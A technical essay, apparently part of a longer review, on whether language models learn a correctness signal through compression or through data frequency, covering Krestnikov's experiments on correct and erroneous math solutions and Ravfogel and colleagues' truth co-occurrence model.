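There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with 199 possible totals, from 0 to 198. In this example, the receiver already has the questions and needs only the answers. If every answer is a random error, each one takes about $\log_2 199 \approx 7.6$ bits to encode. If every answer is correct, an addition program reproduces them all. The table uses an assumed length of 300 bits for this program, although the real length depends on the programming language.

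| Answers | Bits for the rule | Bits per line | Total for 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Always one too many | about 310 | 0 | about 310 |
| Random and wrong | almost none | 7.6 | about 76,000 |

Correct sums take far fewer bits to encode than sums with random errors, because a single rule generates them all. Sums that are always one too high also follow a rule, so they take nearly as few bits even though they are wrong.

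The saving also requires the model to have learned the rule. A model that can't add, but knows how often each total occurs, still needs about 7.4 bits for a correct answer, because middling totals are only somewhat more common than extreme ones. If it can work out only the last digit, it needs about 4 bits.

A similar calculation applies to word order. Twenty distinct words can be arranged in $20!$ orders, about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, so a receiver who knows the words but nothing about their order needs $\log_2 20! \approx 61$ bits to recover it. Knowledge of grammar and meaning could save at most those 61 bits. The real saving is smaller because many sets of words have more than one sensible order. If a thousand orders were equally acceptable, choosing among them would take about 10 bits, and the saving would be about 51.

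### When a validity flag saves bits

None of this yet gives a model a reason to store whether its input is valid. Consider an autoencoder that must reproduce sums, and suppose a fraction $v$ of them are correct and the rest are random errors. The encoder could always store the answer, at 7.6 bits. Or it could store a flag that tells the decoder either "add the numbers yourself" or "the answer follows". On average, the flag takes

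$$h(v) = -v\log_2 v - (1-v)\log_2(1-v)$$

bits, and the answer has to follow only when it is wrong. The average saving is therefore $7.6v - h(v)$. If half the sums are correct, the flag costs 1 bit and avoids 3.8, so it saves 2.8 bits per sum.

The flag saves space only if the decoder can add and uses the flag to decide when to add. If the decoder can't add, the encoder must store the answer anyway, and the flag only adds a bit to the encoding.

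For the flag to be useful, the inputs must also include both correct and incorrect examples. If every sum is correct, the flag never changes and the decoder can always compute the answer. If 99% are correct, an encoder that tolerates some errors could omit the flag and let the decoder replace the wrong answers in the other 1% with right ones. SONAR's training text was mostly well formed, so under the Decoder Efficiency Hypothesis its encoder would have little to gain from recording validity. The possible saving on a jumbled twenty-word sentence is eight times that on a sum, but the training text would have had to include many jumbled sentences for SONAR to benefit.

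A next-token predictor needs a flag even less. When right and wrong sums are equally common, it can assign half its probability to the correct total and spread the other half over the 198 wrong ones. A correct total then takes 1 bit to encode and a wrong one about 8.6, for an average of 4.8 bits. The flagged code has the same average, because dividing the probability this way serves the same purpose as the flag.

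A flag for correctness starts to help a predictor when later text depends on whether earlier text was correct. Suppose the sums come in groups of ten that are either all correct or all random errors. Encoding each sum separately takes 48 bits per group, while a model that keeps track of which kind of group it is in needs 39. Tracking correctness helps in the same way on Ravfogel and colleagues' corpus, which puts true statements next to other true statements.

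Krestnikov writes out the full two-part cost of a corpus that contains both correct and incorrect answers:

$$L(T_1) + L(T_2) + L(\{z_i\}) + \sum_i L(a_i \mid T_{z_i})$$

$T_1$ is the true rule, $T_2$ is the source of the false answers, $a_i$ is the $i$-th answer, and $z_i$ is a flag recording which source it came from. The term $L(\{z_i\})$ is the number of bits needed to encode all the flags, and it is zero if the source can be determined from the problem. For example, if the false rule applied whenever the first number was even, a model could predict every false answer without any flags. It would still have to compute which rule applied, and a probe could detect that computation. The probe would then separate true from false answers in this corpus by detecting whether the first number was even.

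### Why compression and frequency are hard to separate

The SONAR results could not separate compression from frequency because the length of a string's optimal code depends only on how frequent the string is. A line that makes up a thousandth of a corpus takes about 10 bits whether it is true or false. So if the compression explanation is only that correct strings have short codes, it is the same as the data-regularities explanation.

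A rule gives "47 + 38 = 85" a short code even if that line never appeared in training, while a count of past lines does not. An experiment to separate the effects of rules and frequency would therefore keep the frequency of correct and incorrect lines fixed and vary the number of bits needed to state the rule behind them. Krestnikov ran such an experiment on false rules, and the preference for correct answers did not grow with the length of the false rule.

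Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, found an effect of a rule's complexity in image classifiers. Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. They could use the digit's shape, its colour (simple but less reliable), or a watermark (informative, but only after memorising many patterns). The researchers estimated the number of bits needed to describe each rule from how quickly a network learned it. A network that needs many examples to learn a rule predicts poorly for longer, so encoding the correct answers during training takes more bits than it would once the rule is learned. Those extra bits are the estimate for the rule.

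MDL predicts that a network will use a simple rule at first and switch to a more complex one when there is enough data for the complex rule to save more bits in encoding the data than it takes to describe the extra complexity. Marty and colleagues compared the predicted amount of data at each switch with the amount at which trained networks changed cues. The correlation was 0.976. When they increased the number of watermark patterns, the networks needed more data before they relied on the watermarks, as predicted. But with more patterns, each one appears less often, so even this experiment doesn't entirely separate the effect of complexity from that of frequency.

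Reordering the words in a text doesn't change how often each word appears. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models further on ordinary English text and on reordered versions of the same text. For a Llama model with three billion parameters, they report a *perplexity* (2 raised to the number of bits per token) of 4.40 on ordinary text and 8.44 when every sentence had its own random order. These correspond to 2.14 and 3.08 bits per token. Over twenty tokens, the random order takes 19 extra bits to encode, well under the limit of 61.

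In another version, the words were scrambled by a fixed rule. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) describes the rule from earlier experiments of this kind, in which all sentences of the same length are reordered in the same way. Writing down one order for each length up to twenty words takes only about 520 bits. After that, an ideal compressor would need no more bits per sentence than it does for ordinary English. The Llama model needed 2.59 bits per token, 0.45 more than for ordinary text. It needed no extra bits for completely reversed text, which follows an even shorter rule.

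Larger models were better at exploiting the regularity in the fixed order. In the Qwen2.5 family, perplexity on the fixed order was 21.8% above that of ordinary text for the smallest model and 17.0% above for the largest. For the random order, which has no such regularity, the gap grew from 33.6% to 39.3%. These results favour learnable structure over word frequency as the explanation, but shuffling also breaks up common word pairs, and the models had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary English. The effect of word order may also vary between languages. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) altered word order by degrees in ten European languages and attributed differences in how well models learned them to their vocabularies.

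### The best compressor of arithmetic does arithmetic

Compression and reasoning partly overlap. The shortest description of 10,000 correct sums is a program that adds, so a model that compresses them as far as possible has to do addition. The writer Ted Chiang made this argument in a 2023 essay on ChatGPT for *The New Yorker*. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) cites several researchers who connect compression with generalisation more broadly.

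Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Near the end of a murder mystery, the text reveals the murderer's name, and a model that can predict the name must have worked it out from the evidence. The author didn't have to do this, because an author can choose the murderer first and then write the clues. Predicting a text can therefore require more computation than writing it.

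Finzi and colleagues tested a version of this idea on chess. They trained models on the same games written in two ways, with the final board position either after the moves or before them. Inferring the moves from the position is much harder than working out the position from the moves. With enough computing power, the position-first models learned more structure, by the researchers' estimate, although they predicted the text less well. After further training, they were also better at judging which side had the advantage, but no better at chess puzzles.

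Small networks provide practical examples of the ideal compressor. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to minimise the bits needed to describe the network plus the bits needed to encode the data with it. Some learned to add. The networks often reached 100% accuracy and were simple enough for the researchers to prove that they would be right on any input.

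### A limited learner may stop at an approximation

The argument holds for the best compressor, and a trained model may fall well short of the best. Suppose that addition takes 300 bits to learn, and that a rule for the last digit alone takes 100 and leaves 4 bits per answer to encode. With fewer than about 30 sums, a learner compresses best with no rule at all. Between 30 and 50, it compresses best with the last-digit rule, and above 50 with full addition. A probe on a learner in the middle range would separate right sums from wrong ones only when the wrong answer had a different last digit from the right one.

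Standard training also reduces only the data part of the two-part code and does not directly count the bits for the rule. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) studied a simple artificial language and found that the correct solution was an optimum under MDL but not under the usual training objectives, even with common methods to prevent overfitting.

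In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with networks that already solved six such languages perfectly and optimised them further. On a tiny fragment of English, optimising without any penalty on the weights left the code length of test sentences 39.4% above the best possible. Two standard penalties that keep weights small left gaps of 12.6% and 21.0%. Minimising the full two-part code length left a gap of 2.0% and shrank the network's description from 870 bits to 414. The results show that ordinary training can move a network away from an exact rule, but these networks are tiny compared with language models, so the results don't show how often this happens at scale.

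*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that the language models of the time did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons responded, for example, when the result fell in a certain range or had a certain pattern of digits. Together, such rules can produce the right answer. For 47 + 38, one might narrow the total to the eighties and another might give a last digit of 5, which leaves only 85. Both rules compute something from the particular numbers, so a correctness signal built on them would count as reasoning under the working definition used here, even though they do not follow the method taught in school.

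The encoding a model learns depends on available computation as well as data. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict a row of cells many steps ahead, where a short rule updates the row at each step. Models that had to give the final row directly learned more and more about the patterns that move and collide in such rows. Models that could write out the intermediate rows did worse at first, but past a certain amount of computing power their total description length suddenly dropped, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself. Approximating the result from patterns took more bits to describe than the exact rule, but less computation to use. Finzi and colleagues expect such sudden simplifications to be uncommon in natural data.

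### Language models as lossy compressors

A lossy compressor discards part of its input, as JPEG discards fine variations in colour. Chiang's essay compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, suggested instead that training removes the randomness from human writing, as a factory removes water from orange juice to make concentrate, and that generating text adds randomness back. In MDL terms, the model keeps the rules and drops most of the bits that identify particular documents.

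*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much information a model's hidden states hold about the input, $I(X;Z)$, and about the text that follows, $I(Y;Z)$. The ratio $I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z)$ approaches 1 when the model keeps only what helps it predict. In a model with seven billion parameters, information about the following text rose early in training, and then, in a second phase, information about the input slowly fell. A model with 32 billion parameters followed the same course, but one with a billion failed to compress its hidden states in the second phase. Next-token training seems to produce compact hidden states in models that are large enough, even though it does not require them.

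Conklin and colleagues measured the ratio on ordinary web text. Across 47 models, it correlated at 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks, while information about the following text did not predict performance by itself (correlation 0.08). The ratio also predicted scores on mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge separately, but not on instruction following. These results link compression to ability across models, but they do not show that compression causes a correctness signal. Better training could improve both, and the researchers did not compare correct with incorrect text. Most of the information they found in hidden states concerned the current token and the few before it.

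If models keep what helps them predict, their hidden states should retain correctness only to the extent that it helps predict later text, and they should learn common patterns before rare ones. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) treats a language model as a two-part code and derives that, as data and model size grow, models first learn widespread patterns of syntax and then progressively rarer knowledge. On this account, a signal for grammar should appear earlier and be stronger than one for obscure facts.

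Most of the bits in any text are unrelated to rules. Finzi and colleagues divided the information in several datasets into structure that a model could learn and a remainder it could not predict. English text had more structure than chess games or images, but structure was still a tiny fraction of its information. The code length of a whole string is therefore a poor measure of its correctness.

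## Models trained on correct and incorrect answers to the same problems

If models favour correct text because one short rule generates it, they should stop favouring it when an equally short rule generates the errors. This is hard to test in an ordinary language model, because its developers did not control how often each fact and each error appeared in its training text. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect solutions, and varied how the incorrect ones were made. The March 2026 version of the work reported that models prefer correct answers when the errors are hard to compress. The November 2026 version, which uses a better measure and adds control experiments, still finds part of the original difference between errors that are hard to compress and errors that are easy to compress, but withdraws most of the argument that compression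 explains it.

### The corpus and the two kinds of error

The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appears once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Both solutions are short derivations in English with the same format, and neither is labeled as correct or incorrect.

One algebra problem is to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x. The correct derivation expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and ends with 2x + 15. To make a random error, the generator replaces a step with a plausible wrong result, such as 2x + 11. To make a coherent error, it applies one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, to every problem of the same type. The bracket then becomes 6x + 5 and the answer 2x + 5. A model can learn to predict the coherent errors but not the random ones.

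Krestnikov trained models in four sizes, from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), with 4 to 12 layers. The models processed text one character at a time. Krestnikov repeated training four times for most conditions, using different random seeds. Later experiments used models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. Here, a model "prefers" a solution if it assigns that solution a higher probability, given the problem.

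### Why pair accuracy misleads

The March version relied on *pair accuracy*, how often a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one sampled incorrect solution. A 50% baseline is right for coherent errors, because each problem has only one wrong solution, but not for random errors, because the generator could have made many different errors.

Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers. Half of the solutions in the training text are correct, and each of the rest gives one of the wrong answers at random. A model that only copies these frequencies assigns a probability of 0.5 to the right answer and 0.05 to each wrong one. Its pair accuracy is 100% because the right answer is more probable than any single wrong one, even though the wrong answers together are as probable as the right one.

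The November version instead uses the *aggregate share*:

$$\text{share} = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct}) + \sum_{e} p(e)}$$

The sum covers every error $e$ that the generator could have produced for the problem. In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5. A model that copies the frequencies scores exactly 50%, no matter how many different strings its errors are spread over. Krestnikov could list all the possible errors because a program generated them.

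A share below 50% is harder to interpret because it can reflect a lack of skill rather than a preference for errors. A model that hasn't learned to solve the problem might give 0.10 to the right answer and 0.08 to each of ten wrong ones. The right answer would still beat each wrong one, but its share would be only 11%. To see how much skill matters, Krestnikov trained control models on correct solutions alone, which should ideally score 100%. With 18 possible errors per problem, the control with 86 million parameters scored 99.7%, and the one with 3.5 million scored only 64.1%.

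The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on corpora with one, two or four random errors for each correct solution. Pair accuracy fell from 88.7% to 79.4% and then 76.3% as the number of errors rose. On the aggregate share, the models scored 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%, while a model that copied the frequencies in its corpus would score 50%, 33.3% and 20%. The trained models' lead over such a model therefore grew from 6 points to 16. Among solutions of equal length, it grew from 7 points to 11.

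### A small preference over random errors

Krestnikov used a second corpus, in which each problem appears only once, with either a correct or an incorrect solution. The table gives the results for both corpora.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, main corpus, random errors | Aggregate share, main corpus, random errors | Aggregate share, second corpus, random errors | Aggregate share, second corpus, coherent errors |
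|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

On the main corpus, only the largest model preferred correct solutions to random errors. Its aggregate share was 59.0%, 9 points above the baseline. Measured by pair accuracy, which was 87.4%, its lead was about four times as large. The smaller models also had pair accuracies well above 50%, despite showing no preference in aggregate. On the second corpus, the preference appeared at 12 million parameters and levelled off at about 59%.

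The model that encodes this corpus in the fewest bits matches its frequencies, so its share is exactly 50%. A share of 59% requires about 0.02 extra bits per solution. Compression alone therefore doesn't predict the preference, which is a small departure from the best possible compression and must come from what is easy or hard for the network to learn.

A share above 50% might not mean that the model has moved probability towards the truth. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to the correct answer, 0.35 to errors the generator could produce, and 0.15 to strings the generator never produces. The aggregate share leaves out the last group, so it comes to 0.5 / 0.85, or 59%. Such a model would have learned the correct rule well but the range of possible errors only roughly. Measuring how much probability the model gives to strings the generator never produces would show whether this is happening.

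The 59.0% also comes from problems that the models had seen in training. In a separate experiment, Krestnikov trained models on 500,000 texts and tested them on about 2,500 new problems. Among solutions of equal length, the 86-million-parameter models had a share of only 45.5% against random errors. Only two models, both based on the newer Qwen3 design, were clearly above 50%, with 56.8% at 418 million parameters and 54.9% at 474 million. A model of similar size with the older GPT-2 design averaged 51.2%, and only one of its two training runs showed a preference. The result therefore depends on the network's design as well as its size.

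### No preference over coherent errors

The aggregate share against coherent errors on the main corpus ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. This apparent slight preference for the false rules may reflect length, because the false rules tend to give shorter solutions. In the earlier example, "6x + 5" has one character fewer than "6x + 15". An imperfect model gives a little probability to other characters at every step, so a longer solution loses more. If a model lost 10% at each character, a solution with one extra character would have a share of about 47% against an otherwise equally probable one.

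On average, the coherent errors were 0.58 characters shorter than the correct solutions. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the share rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%, and on the second corpus it was between 49.3% and 49.9%. Length therefore accounts for much of the shortfall, and the small remainder does not favour correct solutions.

On the second corpus, correct solutions won 47.2% of comparisons when the true and false rules were equally common, 27.8% when the false rule produced 60% of the solutions, and 9.6% when it produced 80%. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has a single wrong solution. These models had no built-in tendency to favour a true rule over a consistent false one and followed whichever was more common, as the data-regularities explanation predicts.

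### Several false rules and longer false rules

The compression explanation also predicts that the preference for correct answers grows as the description of the errors gets longer. Krestnikov tested this prediction in two ways, and it failed both times.

One test used several false rules for each type of problem and applied one at random to each problem. Each rule was short, but with $N$ rules, recording which one applied would take an extra $\log_2 N$ bits per problem, or 1 bit for two rules and 3.3 bits for ten. The table shows the results for the smallest models.

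| Number of false rules | Pair accuracy | Aggregate share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

The March version presented the jump in pair accuracy between one false rule and two as its most revealing result, and interpreted it as the point at which the false system becomes too hard to compress. But a model that copies frequencies would also produce a jump. With two false rules, it gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.25 to each wrong one, so the correct answer scores higher in every comparison. The aggregate share did not show the predicted rise. It stayed the same between one false rule and two and then fell, possibly because such small models have limited skill.

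Krestnikov had also compressed the correct and incorrect solutions with gzip, a standard file compressor, in nine experimental conditions. Pair accuracy tended to be higher where the incorrect solutions were harder to compress than the correct ones (correlation 0.67). However, four of the nine conditions used several false rules, and adding rules both raises pair accuracy and makes the errors more varied. Across the five conditions in the table, this difference in compressibility had a correlation of −0.90 with the aggregate share. Five points are too few to establish a negative relationship, but in the November version Krestnikov no longer treats the gzip result as evidence for compression.

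The other test made a single false rule longer. The rule stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants and used one of them in each problem, and the model could not predict which. At 86 million parameters, the aggregate share was 55.6% with one constant, 51.9% with 4, 52.6% with 16 and 51.3% with 64. A rule with 64 constants is much longer than one with 4, but it did not increase the preference for correct answers.

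When Krestnikov counted all of the possible errors, the correct answer's share of the probability showed no trend as the number of constants grew. When the correct answer was compared only with the one wrong answer that the corpus contained for that problem, its share rose steadily from 55.6% to 71.8%, which could easily have been taken as confirmation of the compression explanation. The share rose because, with more constants, the model divided its probability among more possible errors, so each one received less.

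The rule with one constant is an exception to the pattern for coherent errors. It is a single consistent rule, so correct answers should have had a share of about 50%. Instead, their share was 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters, 63.0% at 12 million, 57.5% at 26 million and 55.6% at 86 million. Length can't explain this, because the correct and incorrect solutions differed by less than 0.05 characters on average. The compression explanation predicts the reverse, that the shortest false rule should do best against the correct one. Using the constant may add a step that is hard for small networks to learn, which would fit the decline at larger sizes.

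### Errors the model can predict

Krestnikov next varied how easily a model could predict the errors. The false answer to a × b was the true product plus one of ten stored numbers, and digits in the problem determined which number to add. For example, if the digits in 37 × 24 correspond to the stored number 12, the false answer is 888 + 12 = 900. The choice depended on one digit in the easiest version and on two or three in the harder ones. All three versions used the same kind of ten-number table, so they differed mainly in how hard it was to learn which number to add.

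To check whether the models had learned to predict the errors, Krestnikov compared the correct answer with the selected wrong answer alone. A model that couldn't tell which of the ten numbers to add would divide the probability it gives to wrong answers evenly among ten of them, so the correct answer's share would be 10/11, or about 91%. If the model had learned the selection and copied the frequencies, the share would be 50%. With one digit, models from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters scored between 63.8% and 71.8%, so they had partly learned the selection. The models trained with two digits scored 85.9% and 88.6%, and those trained with three scored 89.7% and 91.6%, all close to the 91% expected if they had learned nothing about the selection.

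The aggregate share fell below 50% when the selection depended on one digit, and this result recurred in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. When the selection depended on more digits, the share rose back to about 50%. The number of stored constants had made no consistent difference in the earlier experiment, but making the errors more predictable did. This suggests that predictability is the important difference between random and coherent errors.

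A trained model also needs fewer bits to encode an error it can predict, but that only restates the probabilities it assigns. An explanation based on compression would need a separate measure of complexity that predicts the model's preferences. Rule length is one such measure, but it did not predict them in these experiments. The measure that worked for Marty and colleagues' image classifiers was based on learning speed, which is closer to predictability than to rule length.

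It is unclear whether a share below 50% means that the models preferred the false answers. The correct answer was still more probable than the selected wrong one, by about two to one in most of the larger models. In the 86-million-parameter models, the correct answer had an average aggregate share of 40.9%, and 77.4% of the probability when compared with the selected error alone. Combining these averages gives roughly 41% for the correct answer, 12% for the selected error and 47% for other possible errors. At this size, most of the probability on wrong answers was on ones that the false rule did not produce for that problem, which looks more like uncertainty than acceptance of the rule.

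Differences in skill may also contribute. The corpora for random and predictable errors used the same generator but different problems, so the models may not have learned multiplication equally well. Larger control models, with 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters, did learn it from error-free text, scoring 96.4% to 99.0% on solutions of equal length. But a model that must also learn a false rule may still assign the correct product a lower probability. Krestnikov therefore reports the drop as a measured change in the share and does not claim a preference for falsehood.

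### Wikipedia, web text and generated answers

The March version also reported the contrast between random and coherent errors in ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced the names, dates and numbers in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. Random substitution used a different replacement each time, while coherent substitution changed, for example, every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models preferred the original paragraph in 70% to 71% of comparisons after training with random substitution, and in 46% to 49% after training with coherent substitution.

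Only the coherent result is still informative. Random substitution creates so many possible paragraphs that a model copying frequencies would get almost every comparison right, so a score of 71% is no evidence of a preference. The aggregate share could not show whether there was a preference either. When Krestnikov tested paragraphs with a single name to replace, each had an average of 2,764 possible errors. Models trained only on the original paragraphs should have scored close to 100%, but they scored between 1.7% and 5.6%, because the tiny probabilities of the individual errors added up to far more than the probability of the correct name.

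The aggregate share worked better with one consistent replacement. Models trained on original text scored about 70%, and models trained on an equal mix of original and altered text averaged 52.4%. The test can therefore detect a preference, and models trained on the mix showed little sign of one. But it used only 25 problems, because few replacements had the same length as the original name.

Krestnikov also mixed contradictory mathematics into educational web pages, where it made up 8% of the text. The March version reports pair accuracies of 76.8% for random errors and 46.7% for coherent ones, each from one training run of a model with about a billion parameters. The November version lists its web-text model at 490 million parameters and treats the pair accuracies as descriptive.

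When the models wrote their own solutions to 500 problems, those trained with random errors did better than those trained with coherent errors. At 86 million parameters, the two groups got 52.8% and 35.6% of the answers right, and at 3.5 million, 30.5% and 20.8%. The largest models trained with random errors solved 79.5% of the differentiation problems but none of the multi-step arithmetic problems.

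This difference doesn't require a preference for truth. The models always wrote the most probable next character, so a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to the right answer and 0.05 to each of ten wrong ones will write the right answer every time. If a single wrong answer also has a probability of 0.5, the model may write either one. Random errors can therefore do little harm to a model's answers even when the model gives errors as much total probability as correct solutions, because no single error is as probable as the right answer.

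### When a false rule conflicts with other evidence

In the main experiments, a false rule never had to agree with anything outside its own problem. False beliefs about the world often conflict with observations, which might make them harder to maintain. In an earlier set of experiments, Krestnikov added such conflicts to the training text. For example, one false rule gave 10 × 5 = 40, and the text then recorded a count of 50 items. In the condition expected to weaken the false rule most, the text gave a different excuse after each failed prediction, so no single rule could cover them all.

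Training on the conflicts did not help the models on ordinary problems. In tests without observations, models trained on the varied excuses preferred the correct solution in 48.2% of comparisons, and models trained on one standard excuse did so in 49.7%. They had learned to handle corrections only in text that contained them. Where the text gave no excuses, the conflicts were also predictable. The false rule's answer was always less than the count by the first number, so a model could learn the size of the gap as one more rule.

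Another experiment linked problems from different areas of mathematics so one calculation served as a check on another. With coherent errors, correct solutions won 70.9% of comparisons in the smallest models, 64.2% in models with 12 million parameters and 60.5% in those with 86 million. Without the checks, the figures were between 47% and 51%. This suggests a false rule can lose its advantage when its consequences have to fit with other calculations. But Krestnikov measured only pair accuracy here, so the size of the effect and its decline in larger models are hard to interpret.

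### From output probabilities to hidden states

Krestnikov measured the probabilities that models assigned to solutions and did not fit any probes, so the results don't directly test the prediction that a correctness signal fails to mark coherent errors as incorrect. A model that gives equal probability to 2x + 15 and 2x + 5 has learned two rules, and its hidden states may well differ depending on which rule the text follows. A probe could then separate the two kinds of solution even though the model has no preference between them, much as a probe did in Villuri and colleagues' model that always answered YES.

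Tracking correctness would also have helped the models little in training, because in this corpus, unlike in the training text that Ravfogel and colleagues used, a solution to one problem carried no information about whether the next would be correct.

Krestnikov ran the experiments alone, though the code and individual run results are public. The experiments include more than 500 training runs, but the models are small by current standards, and most were trained almost entirely on short mathematical derivations.

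Larger models trained on ordinary text show a partial parallel. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five existing language models on 59 official corrections to published legal texts. Among answers that clearly matched one version, 45% gave the erroneous one, close to what guessing would produce. An official error, like a coherent one, has a single wrong version written as carefully as the right one. But the models may not have seen both versions in training, so the test can't show that they learned both and had no preference.

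The models did little better when they could see both passages. When asked which one was correct, the four larger models mostly chose the second one, and they picked the same passage in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs. The five models could not identify the corrected passage from its wording, but they chose it in 92.9% of cases when labels identified the original text and the dated correction.

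Training text often contains clues of this kind, such as where a claim was published. *Formality is Favored* (2024) found that when models learn from sources that contradict each other, they prefer some kinds of source, including newspapers and scientific reports. It proposes that this happens because such sources agree more often with the rest of the training data. A model could then use the kind of source to predict which of two conflicting claims will appear. Krestnikov's unlabelled problems did not include this clue.

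## Models trained on text where true statements occur together

Unlike the solutions in Krestnikov's corpus, the statements on an ordinary page may tend to be true or false together. Most statements in a careful encyclopedia are true, for example, while many on a page of conspiracy theories are false. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that this regularity can be enough to produce a correctness signal in a small model, and traced how the model computes it. Theirs is the most complete explanation of a correctness signal in terms of regularities in the data.

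### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

The *truth co-occurrence hypothesis* holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this on real text, using a corpus whose annotators had labelled how certain it is that each event in a document happened. They kept 71,274 event mentions labelled "certain-true" or "certain-false", from 2,913 documents. About 2.1% were certain-false. If these were scattered at random, both mentions in a pair from the same document would be certain-false about 4 times in 10,000. The actual rate was about twice that, at 9 in 10,000.

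This is weaker evidence than it seems. The labels come from *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), whose annotators were told to judge each event from the text alone. An event is certain-false if the text indicates that it didn't happen. "The planned attack never took place" contains a certain-false event, but the sentence may well be true. The check therefore shows that negated events cluster, not that false claims do. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe the documents as news articles, but the documents come from Wikipedia, according to *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020). A collection that included many unreliable pages would be a better test.

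The clustering is also weak. On these figures, knowing whether one event is certain-false reduces uncertainty about the label of another event in the same document by only about 0.0003 bits. False claims may cluster much more than negated events do, and a model could combine evidence from many statements, but nobody has measured either effect here.

### A corpus with one hidden truth bit

In the toy corpus, the link between statements is as strong as possible. Each training example has four tokens, $x\;y\;x'\;y'$, where $y$ is the attribute given for subject $x$ and $y'$ is the attribute given for subject $x'$. For example, $x$ might stand for "the capital of France" and $y$ for "Paris". Every subject $x$ has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. For each example, the generator sets a hidden bit $T$ to 1 with probability $\rho$ and to 0 otherwise. If $T = 1$, both attributes are correct. If $T =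 0$, the generator draws both at random from the set $A$ of all attributes. The examples contain no other clue to $T$, such as style or source, so a model can infer it only by checking whether the first attribute is correct.

Suppose a model has memorised every correct attribute but ignores $T$. Its best prediction for the second attribute is

$$\Pr(y' = g(x')) = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{|A|}$$

with a probability of $(1-\rho)/|A|$ for each wrong attribute. When $\rho$ is 0.99 and there are 512 attributes, the second attribute takes about 0.014 bits to encode in a true example and 15.6 bits in a false one. A model that knows $T$ needs no bits in a true example and $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits in a false one. It saves 0.014 bits in 99% of examples and 6.6 bits in the other 1%, which averages to about 0.08 bits.

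The general formula comes from the same subtraction. With many attributes, the average cost without $T$ approaches

$$-\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho) + (1-\rho)\log_2|A|$$

and the average cost with $T$ is $(1-\rho)\log_2|A|$. The difference, which is the first two terms, is the *binary entropy* of the truth rate, the same quantity as the cost of a validity flag. Inferring $T$ therefore saves 1 bit per example when $\rho = 0.5$, 0.72 bits at 0.8, 0.08 at 0.99, 0.01 at 0.999 and nothing at 1.

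A model that treats the two statements separately in effect encodes the flag $T$ twice, which adds to the code length of each attribute. The first attribute almost always reveals $T$, so a model that remembers $T$ encodes it only once.

### How the model detects a mismatch

The simplest model that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed has one attention layer followed by a normalisation step. The attention layer averages the contributions of the tokens so far, always weighting them equally, and the normalisation step rescales the hidden state to a fixed length. Each symbol has an input entry and an output entry in the hidden state, and the output entry holds the symbol's score as the next token. Training adjusts only a matrix $W$, which determines what each token contributes to the average.

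In the trained model, subjects and attributes make opposite contributions:

$$W e_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)} \qquad W e_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

Here $e$ stands for a symbol's input entry, $u$ for its output entry, and $g^{-1}(y)$ for the subject that attribute $y$ belongs to. The four coefficients are positive. A subject raises the score of its stored attribute, which is how the model recalls the fact, and lowers its own input entry. An attribute raises the input entry of the subject it belongs to and lowers its own score. With all four coefficients set to 1, the contributions look like this:

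| | France (input) | Japan (input) | Paris (output) | Tokyo (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Paris" | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| "Tokyo" | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| "France" + "Paris" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "France" + "Tokyo" | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

When the coefficients are equal, a correct attribute cancels the subject's contribution, while a wrong one leaves four non-zero numbers. When the coefficients are unequal, a correct attribute cancels only part of the subject's contribution, but the squared length of the sum is still smaller than for a wrong attribute, by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$.

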